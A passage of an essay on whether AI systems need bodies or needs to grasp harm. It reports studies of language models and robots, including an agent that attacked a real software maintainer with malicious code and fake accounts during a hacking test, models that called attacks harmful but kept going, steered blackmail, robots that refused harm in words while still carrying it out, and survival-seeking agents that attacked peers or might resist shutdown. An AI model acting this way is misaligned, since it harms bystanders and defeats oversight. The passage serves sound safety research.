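Word associations explain only part of these findings. The language models separated pain from intense pleasant experiences in every case, but the static pain direction was much worse at this. In a later version of their study, Tagliabue and colleagues showed that static vectors do not reproduce the gap between harm to the model and a user's suffering, which was 1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and 0.30 in four sets of static vectors. Barenholtz accepts that static vectors cannot test the changing drug doses or account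 for the effects of steering. The changes in preferences, blackmail and cheating, the deleted photos and the avoided zones therefore still show that these directions can influence behaviour, though not that they are emotions.

Barenholtz's result also supports the view that people's writing contains a lot of knowledge about pain. If averages that don't capture who hurt whom still separate pain from fear and bad news most of the time, a learner that also uses the grammar and the story could learn much more.

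### Representing pain without a body

A representation learned from text seems to provide much of what is needed to know the concept of pain. Models with no body distinguish pain from fear, and felt injuries from numb ones, though no one designed them to.

There is much less evidence about whether models extend the concept to unfamiliar harms. The drug-dose test comes closest, because the danger depended on a number rather than any mention of suffering, but that danger was still a familiar one. A better test would record a model's activations as it reads about the frightened resident and about the woman who asks for the mat because she enjoys the itch. If the "afraid" direction were active only for the resident, the model would be representing the fact that makes the mat harmful. Researchers could then weaken that direction and see whether the model stopped objecting to the mat.

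These representations can also change what a model does. But strengthening the pain direction made Qwen more destructive, and strengthening the "desperate" representation made Claude more willing to blackmail. Neither effect resembles the concern that leads a person to help someone else. In the experiment with the squeezed handle, people who found another person's shocks more unpleasant tended to help more. A comparable test for a model would strengthen its representation of a user's suffering and measure whether the model then gave up more of its own task to relieve that suffering.

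## How agents and robots apply the concept of harm

In July 2026, a hacking exercise accidentally tested whether one AI model would give up part of its task to spare a stranger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 as an agent, meaning that the model could run programs and use websites over many steps. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

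*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. As it acted, the model described its targets as simulated characters.

### Calling an attack harmful and continuing it

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They restarted it from just before the attack, with a simulated internet. On long tasks, such models periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. In some runs they let the model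 continue its task, and in others they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

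Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned about those three runs, but the other 22 are just as informative. A prohibition usually stopped the model, but information about a real victim never did.

Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm a real person. However, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in three models, including Mythos 5.

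The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an opportunity to attack someone who had no part in it:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed, or harmful |
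| Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. The percentages alone would make it look as considerate as Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it received were fabricated.

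### Doubt, training or nothing to lose

Mythos 5 may have attacked because it doubted that the maintainer was real. That doubt would have been correct in the reruns, since the researchers were simulating everything, but the model's reasons were poor. It often argued that the maintainer must be a machine because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, when the year was 2026.

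Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had simply been confused, they should sometimes have made the opposite mistake. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each step, it also called the maintainer simulated more often as the work went on, without evidence to justify the change. The task therefore seems to have caused at least part of the doubt. Anthropic had found a similar bias in other incidents, in which its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

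Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, they may also reward reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model continue. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not have access to the training details.

Haugeland's simpler explanation would be that the model doesn't give a damn. It could say that a real person would be hurt, but nothing that happened to that person, or to itself, could matter to it. This fits what Mythos 5 did, but it doesn't explain the differences between the models. None of the eight has a body, yet their attack rates range from 0% to 60%. Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.3%, although it had not gained a body or anything to lose.

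The newer Anthropic models more often identified the situation as a possible test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, and this may explain some of the improvement in that comparison. A defender of lived stakes could also say that all the models lack a reason to care and that training only determines how often this shows. Testing that idea would require an otherwise similar model that did have something to lose, and nobody has built one.

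People who have bodies and aren't psychopaths also fail to act on what they know. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students one at a time to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Some hurried past him even though they were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late.

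Hurrying to finish a task can therefore keep people from acting on their judgment, even when they have feelings and much to lose. People and models may still differ. Darley and Batson noticed that students who had not stopped often seemed anxious when they arrived. In the replayed incident, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Similarly, the models that could rate how strongly a word relates to emotion seldom mentioned emotion when they listed what came to mind. However, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a later model, Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

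When asked, Mythos 5 could usually apply the concept of harm to a strange case once it had enough information about the victim. But it did not tend to ask on its own whether an action would cause harm, or to stop when the answer was yes.

### Learning to act well by giving advice

Training can produce some of that tendency in a model without a body. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They gave it fictional jobs in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

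The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When they replaced the answers with ones that also explained the values behind the AI's decision, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice conversations improved the model's conduct as an agent as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. In the conversations, a person asks about a dilemma of their own, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something reasonable, and the model gives a careful answer. The model does not face the dilemma itself and only has to talk. It also did better in a broader set of checks on its behaviour.

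The training's success depended on the quality of the advice. A model drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, in which the narrator describes the character's reasons and inner state. In one experiment, training on many of these stories and on documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

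McDowell's outsider could not follow a community's use of "cruel" without understanding what its members have against cruelty. These experiments suggest something similar about conduct, since the model learned little it could use elsewhere from examples of the right choice but a good deal from explanations of it. But the explanations were text, and the model learned from them with nothing at stake in the dilemmas.

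This learning may not carry over to every situation. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has used these methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out later, in June 2026, so it probably had such training before it attacked the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

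The theology students had bodies and were inconsistent too, so inconsistency in values learned from books is only weak evidence that values need a body. The same model can also behave well or badly depending on what its developers put in the training data. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to such conversations, the model's conduct as an agent improved faster, even though the tools were of no use there, and the lack of a body does not explain that improvement.

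### How a language model comes to move an arm

An agent that works through a computer has neither kind of embodiment. The robot in the care home has the external kind, and a vision-language-action model might control it. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is an example of how engineers build such a model.

Developers start with a multimodal model that has learned from a vast number of web pages and pictures. People then operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the instruction, the camera image and the movement at each moment. RT-2's developers turned every movement into eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, one gives the opening of the gripper, and the last indicates whether the task is finished. The developers divided the range of each of the seven movement numbers into 256 steps. If the hand can move up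 to 5 cm in either direction, for example, step 128 means staying still and step 192 means moving about 2.5 cm one way.

The model can then produce these numbers the same way it produces words. Its training continues on a mix of robot recordings and web material, so that it learns to move without losing its earlier abilities. Some later models generate smooth movements with a separate component, but they still build on a model trained on text and images.

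The model therefore has most of its concepts before it controls a robot. When asked for a drink for someone who was tired, a version of RT-2 chose an energy drink. The robot recordings showed objects moving around an office kitchen and could not have taught it what tiredness is or what people drink for it. They could teach it even less about harm, because the people who operate robots for such recordings try not to hurt anyone and do not injure people to provide examples of what to avoid.

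Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, uses two models. One interprets the scene and plans in words, and the other turns each step into movement. In such a robot, the planning model, which does not directly control the motors, would mostly determine whether the robot lays the itching mat.

Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, argue that no meaning can come from language models moving robots' bodies "as puppets". They point out that seeing an Aramaic word next to the thing it names helps someone who cannot read Aramaic only if the thing is already familiar. They want robots to build up a connected history of their own actions and to learn with people. Infants who have carried objects themselves look ahead to where another person will put something down. A robot with a similar history might notice earlier that a full kettle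 is about to tip over. That would help it foresee injuries, but the robot would not learn from this why a scald is bad for anyone. The argument is also based on how humans develop, not on a comparison of robots with and without such a history.

### Whether robot models foresee injury

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which Pierre Sermanet and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether the models that control robots recognise dangerous or undesirable actions. The researchers used other models to turn photographs of real scenes and hospital injury reports into situations a robot might face, then compared the tested models' judgments with people's. The highest agreement, 84.3%, came from a model given a list of rules that another model had drafted and then revised to allow for exceptions. These rules worked better than rules written by people or no rules.

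Hospital reports are a good source of realistic accidents, but they over-represent harms that bring people to hospital. A model could do well on a test based on these reports by using facts that are common in text, such as that knives cut and wet floors are slippery.

ASIMOV-2.0, published later in 2025 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, adds generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. A model has to anticipate the danger and recognise when to intervene. These videos are closer to the silent clips that people born without pain found harder to judge than descriptions. Another part of the benchmark tests whether models respect the physical limits of a particular robot. Training models to reason explicitly about those limits improved their performance on this part, so models can learn some of what a body can safely do through instructions and further training.

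Tests of injury would miss a harm like the mat's. Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues came closer to testing for this kind of harm in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). They asked several chatbots of the time whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. The models overwhelmingly approved of taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on these aids have compared losing one to having a leg broken. Approval is not always a mistake, because a carer may have a good reason to move a crutch, for example when its owner has sat down to eat. But a careful assistant would ask for the reason first. Newer models may well do better.

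As with Mythos 5, recognizing that an action is harmful does not guarantee that a robot will avoid it. *BadRobot* (2024) describes robots whose language model refused a harmful request in words but still sent the commands to carry it out. Safety training on what a model says may not carry over to the commands it sends, just as training in conversation did not fully prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent.

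None of these tests isolates the effect of having a body. To do that, researchers would ask a model the same questions about harm before and after training it on robot movement. No such comparison seems to have been published for a vision-language-action model. In the closest one, from its 2025 report on the first Gemini Robotics models, Google DeepMind gave ASIMOV questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash and to Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Gemini 2.0 with extra training in reasoning about space and physical tasks. The two models performed similarly, but the extra training taught Gemini Robotics-ER to reason about scenes and plan actions more than to control a body, so the result provides little evidence about external embodiment.

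A proper comparison would also need a third model given the same amount of training on an unrelated task, such as video game controls. Training on a narrow task can make a model forget things it knew. If a model's judgments of harm got worse after robot training, forgetting might be the reason, in which case the third model would show the same decline.

### A body without much to lose

Even a clear improvement would show only that moving and sensing help. A robot's computer may stop the arm before a joint breaks, but this only protects equipment, as when an overheating phone slows down. The robot does not need the arm to get food, avoid pain or go on living. Engineers can also load the same trained model into another machine, whereas Incao and colleagues write that a body, in the sense that matters for human experience, cannot be "worn and abandoned".

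Damage can matter even if it can be repaired. A broken arm is bad for a night worker even if it heals perfectly, because it hurts and she cannot lift her child or earn her usual wages for several weeks. If the robot spends several weeks in a workshop, the care home has to find someone else to put down the mat.

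## Simulated agents with bodily needs

The care home's robot has no needs, but a programmer can give a simulated agent needs without giving it a physical body. For example, the agent can have an energy level that falls over time, and stop acting when the energy runs out. Experiments with such agents can test whether having needs of its own leads an agent to be concerned about the needs of others.

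### Turning a need into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring it the most reward. Designers usually choose the reward directly, such as points in a game. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives it from the agent's simulated body instead. The designer picks a set point for an internal state such as energy. The drive, D, measures how far the agent is from the set point, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

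r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here D_t is the drive before the action, D_{t+1} is the drive after it, and β is a constant that sets the scale.

In one simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent is rewarded for eating when it is hungry and penalized when it is full. The set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is the fall in drive multiplied by β, which is 100. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy and a meal adds 0.1. If an agent at −0.3 eats, its energy rises to −0.203 and its drive falls from 0.090 to 0.041, so the reward is about 4.9. If an agent at 0.1 eats, its energy rises to 0.197 and its drive also rises, so the reward is about −2.9.

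### Eating or passing the food

Brown capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. Yoshida and Man simulated a simplified version of this situation with two agents. One agent has all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

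The agent with the food came in four versions. The basic version regulated only its own energy, and the observing version also received information about the partner's energy. In the coupled version, the partner's drive became part of the agent's own:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

The weight w was 0.5. The remaining version had both the coupling and the information.

The basic and observing versions rarely passed food, and their simulations soon ended. The simulations ran much longer for both versions with the coupling. Of these two, the agent that could not see its partner's energy passed food very often, while the agent that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

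A calculation that looks only one step ahead shows how the coupling works. It is a simplification, because the real agents learned from rewards over many steps. In this simulation, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. An agent that eats is sure to have high energy afterwards. If a fed agent passes the food instead, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which costs it 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29, on average. If the partner is hungry, passing also lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, which lowers the agent's own drive by 2.94w. So passing pays once w exceeds about 0.1. The same reasoning covers the other cases:

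| Agent | Partner | Cost of passing | Gain from passing | Passing pays if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0.29 | 2.94w | 0.1 |
| Fed | Fed | 0.29 | 0.29w | 1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.94 | 2.94w | 1 |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.94 | 0.29w | 10 |

With w at 0.5, an agent that sees both energy levels should pass food only when it is fed and its partner is hungry. A fed agent that cannot see its partner's energy should pass food whenever it estimates the chance that its partner is hungry at more than about 11%, which may be why the trained agent passed food so often. With w at 0, passing food never benefits the agent, however much it knows about its partner.

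Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two more demanding simulations. In one, the partner was stuck at one end of a row of five squares and the food was at the other, so helping meant carrying the food to the partner. In the other, both agents could move around a field, but either might have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. In both simulations, only coupled agents learned to help.

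### Where the concern came from

These agents cared for each other because their designers had built in a term for the partner's welfare; having needs of their own did not produce that care. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), concludes that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis.

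The agent would have helped its partner even if it had no needs of its own. The reward is the reduction in drive, so the coupling rewards the agent half as much for its partner's relief as for its own. If the designers removed D_self and kept the partner's term, the best policy would be to pass food at every step, and they could give the same goal to a robot that needs nothing.

Self-interest gave a well-fed agent no reason to keep its partner from starving, even though the partner's starvation ended the simulation for both. An agent that stays fed has the same drive at every step, so its reward is 0 for as long as the simulation runs, and it loses no reward when the simulation ends.

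The field simulation is a better test of self-interest, because an agent that helps may later need help itself. The uncoupled agents still did not learn to help. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward lost 1% of its value for each step of delay, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its full value. Agents that planned much further ahead might have learned to help out of self-interest.

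The observing agent's failure is also limited evidence that observation cannot lead to helping. Eating was always better for the agent's own energy, so information about the partner could not change its choice. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, makes this point about a smaller version of the experiment and adds that observation might support helping in a richer system. For example, a robot with instructions to keep the resident comfortable could act on what it observed without having needs of its own.

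In Sanyal's version, the agent gave up its only piece of food once the weight on the partner's distress reached about 0.91. With the coupling, the agent finished with an energy of 0.54 and its partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 without it. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched the coupling off or supplied the wrong energy level for the partner. In a corridor where the agent had to carry food to its partner, it did so when living and moving used little energy. When living and moving used more, the agent did not save its partner at any weight Sanyal tried, up to 1.

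### What a similar body adds

In the experiments so far, the simulation supplied the partner's exact energy level. People have to infer how others feel from their faces, voices and movements. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed formula produced from its energy. Both agents had the same formula but did not know it. The agent with the food could compare its own expression with its own energy, learn to infer energy from expression, and then use this to estimate its partner's energy.

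This is how long the pairs survived in the row of five squares, in steps:

| Agent with the food | Had learned to read expressions | Had not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Used the reading only as information | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the reading | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

In this simulation, a partner that started at the set point and never ate would starve after about 333 steps, so the agents that used the reading only as information did almost nothing for their partners, even though they estimated hunger well. Agents with the coupling had a motive to relieve their partner's hunger, and they did far better even when they estimated it poorly with an untrained, random formula for reading expressions, although results varied widely from run to run. Yoshida and Man did not expect these agents to do better and do not fully understand why they did.

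An observer with a similar body can learn from its own body which outward signs go with which internal states. The agent always knows how hungry it is when it makes a certain expression, and a nurse knows how she moves her feet when they itch. But this works only as far as the two bodies are alike. The volunteers who took a placebo painkiller judged another person's pain by their own and got it wrong. The resident may also no longer show fear or discomfort in the way the nurse would.

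A machine could instead get such examples from videos of patients who could say what they felt. A body is therefore a convenient source of this knowledge, but not the only possible one.

### From vulnerability to care by way of empowerment

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the food-sharing experiments as support for their theory, but the theory goes beyond what the experiments showed. They argue that designers do not have to add concern for others, because a mortal agent needs control over a wide range of possible futures and so has a reason to protect the agents that help it keep that control.

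The technical name for this control is empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later sensor readings)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later readings. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could bring about, whether or not it does. An agent whose actions change nothing has 0 bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

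Suppose the resident can choose between staying in bed and going to the chair, the window or the bathroom. She has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over where she will be in a few minutes. If fear of the itching mat keeps her in bed, she has 0 bits. Empowerment can therefore represent the loss of freedom as a harm even though it involves little pain. But she can still physically cross the mat, so a calculation that ignored her fear would still give 2 bits. To measure the loss, the machine would first have to recognise that fear keeps her in bed.

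The step from survival to empowerment is plausible in a changing world but not in every world. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) compared a simulated agent that sought as much variety as possible with one that sought only food. Like empowerment, variety favours agents that keep many futures open, though the two are not quite the same. The variety-seeking agent stored energy and explored all four rooms of its world. The food-seeking agent mostly stayed beside one food source and lived just as long, even though the researchers had randomised some of its actions to match the two lifespans. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that an animal relying on one source will die when that source fails.

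The same study introduced an agent with a pet, an example that Christov-Moore and colleagues present as a simple form of altruism. The agent could open or close a fence that confined the pet. Its goal combined variety in its own actions with unpredictability in what happened next, including where the pet went. When the designers gave this unpredictability no weight, the fence was open about half the time and the pet stayed confined for most of the simulation. When they weighted the two equally, the fence was open nearly all the time.

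This example also depends on a weight the designers chose. The pet moved at random, so freeing it made the world less predictable. The same preference for unpredictability could attract an agent to a room where random forces pushed it around. Whether the pet wanted to get out made no difference. The agent would presumably have opened the fence just as readily for a ball that rolled around at random.

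Daniel Polani, who co-wrote the paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues, also co-wrote a later study of agents that seek only their own empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum turned at its own hinge in whatever way most increased its empowerment, meaning its control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, although each then generally had less control than a dominant pendulum did. The weaker pendulum did best when the researchers changed the stronger one's goal to maximising the weaker one's empowerment. It could then get upright in cases where it could not have done so alone.

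The pendulums could not die and planned only 1.3 seconds ahead, so their behavior does not refute a theory about mortal agents with long lives. But care matters most when one side is much stronger, as the strong pendulum was and as a robot that can lift the resident is, so the theory needs to work in such cases.

Expanding the boundary of the robot's self may not help the resident either. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent to include others who are reliable, coordinate with it and share its future interests. The robot is therefore unlikely to include a resident who is confused, cannot speak and has nothing to offer it. If it cooperates only for long-term advantage, it has no reason to continue once she can no longer provide any. People often look after such residents, so human care probably has some other source as well.

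Designers could make someone else's empowerment the machine's goal instead of relying on the machine's own advantage, but they would have to decide whose. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the goal also included the bystander's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user did worse at the task. If the care home's staff are the robot's users, the resident is a bystander, and the robot could reduce her empowerment by maximising theirs.

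### Machines that might refuse to be switched off

A machine with a drive to survive has a reason to resist being switched off. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated world where they would die without energy, but did not tell them to survive. When told to fetch treasure, GPT-4o always complied if the path was safe, but only 33% of the time if it had to cross deadly poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always complied in both cases.

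In another test, two agents were low on energy and had no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attacks to 17% of trials. The percentages suggest only six trials per model, and newer models have replaced all those tested. Still, every agent faced the same simulated death, so mortality does not explain why some attacked and others shared. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

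Incentives can also lead such agents to help each other. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen (2026) made language-model agents spend energy on every piece of text they wrote and deactivated any agent that ran out. When given incentives to cooperate, agents donated energy to reactivate others, and sometimes were deactivated themselves as a result.

In response to the worry about shutdown, Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world may be more dangerous if it has no stake in that world, and that a vulnerable machine may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They also expect that an agent will be careful about drastic actions once it has learned how hard some losses are to undo.

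Being less dangerous than the machine it is compared with does not make this agent safe, because its caution could also lead it to resist people who want to switch it off. Under the theory's definitions, permanent shutdown is the most irreversible state and leaves the agent with no empowerment, so an agent that avoids irreversible losses has the strongest reason to avoid it.

Designers might be able to separate having needs from wanting to survive. The fed agent in the food-sharing experiment needed food but lost nothing when the simulation ended. A robot built this way might have less reason to resist being switched off. But the argument from mortality to care would not apply to it, because that argument assumes an agent that must keep itself going.

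### Whether it would be wrong to build them

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) raises a different objection, that machines with needs might suffer. He calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that a few million people could be responsible for the suffering of a far larger number of machines.

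Metzinger proposes four conditions that are necessary for a system to suffer, but doesn't claim that they are sufficient. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have states that it wants to end. It must also be unable to experience those states as representations, so that the pain seems undeniably real and its own. Yoshida and Man train their agents to reduce a number, which is at most a crude version of a state that a system wants to end. Nothing suggests that the agents meet the other conditions. A robot would be much closer to suffering if it had a conscious model of its own body and could not recognise it as a model, because it would experience any bad state in that model as its own.

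He also warns that suffering could become commercially attractive, because companies might want a source of motivation that works across many kinds of task and that the machine cannot remove. Lived stakes are supposed to provide something very similar. Even if distress did make a machine more considerate, its makers would have to justify causing that distress.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands. But it is hard to be confident that no machine could suffer. For example, the pain direction in language models can change what a model does, and nobody knows how to tell whether such a state feels like anything.

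Metzinger thinks engineers might be able to block one of the four conditions by building a machine that represents its unmet needs as facts about a system without experiencing them as its own. He also thinks a rational machine might lack the human craving to go on existing, which he considers one of the deepest causes of suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether something could regulate behaviour as pain does without any suffering.

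If engineers did manage this, the machine would have needs but would not suffer. That might be enough for Christov-Moore and colleagues, who define vulnerability by what can happen to an agent's abilities, not by what the agent feels. It would not be enough for Véliz, who thinks a machine could become a moral agent only if it could be hurt.
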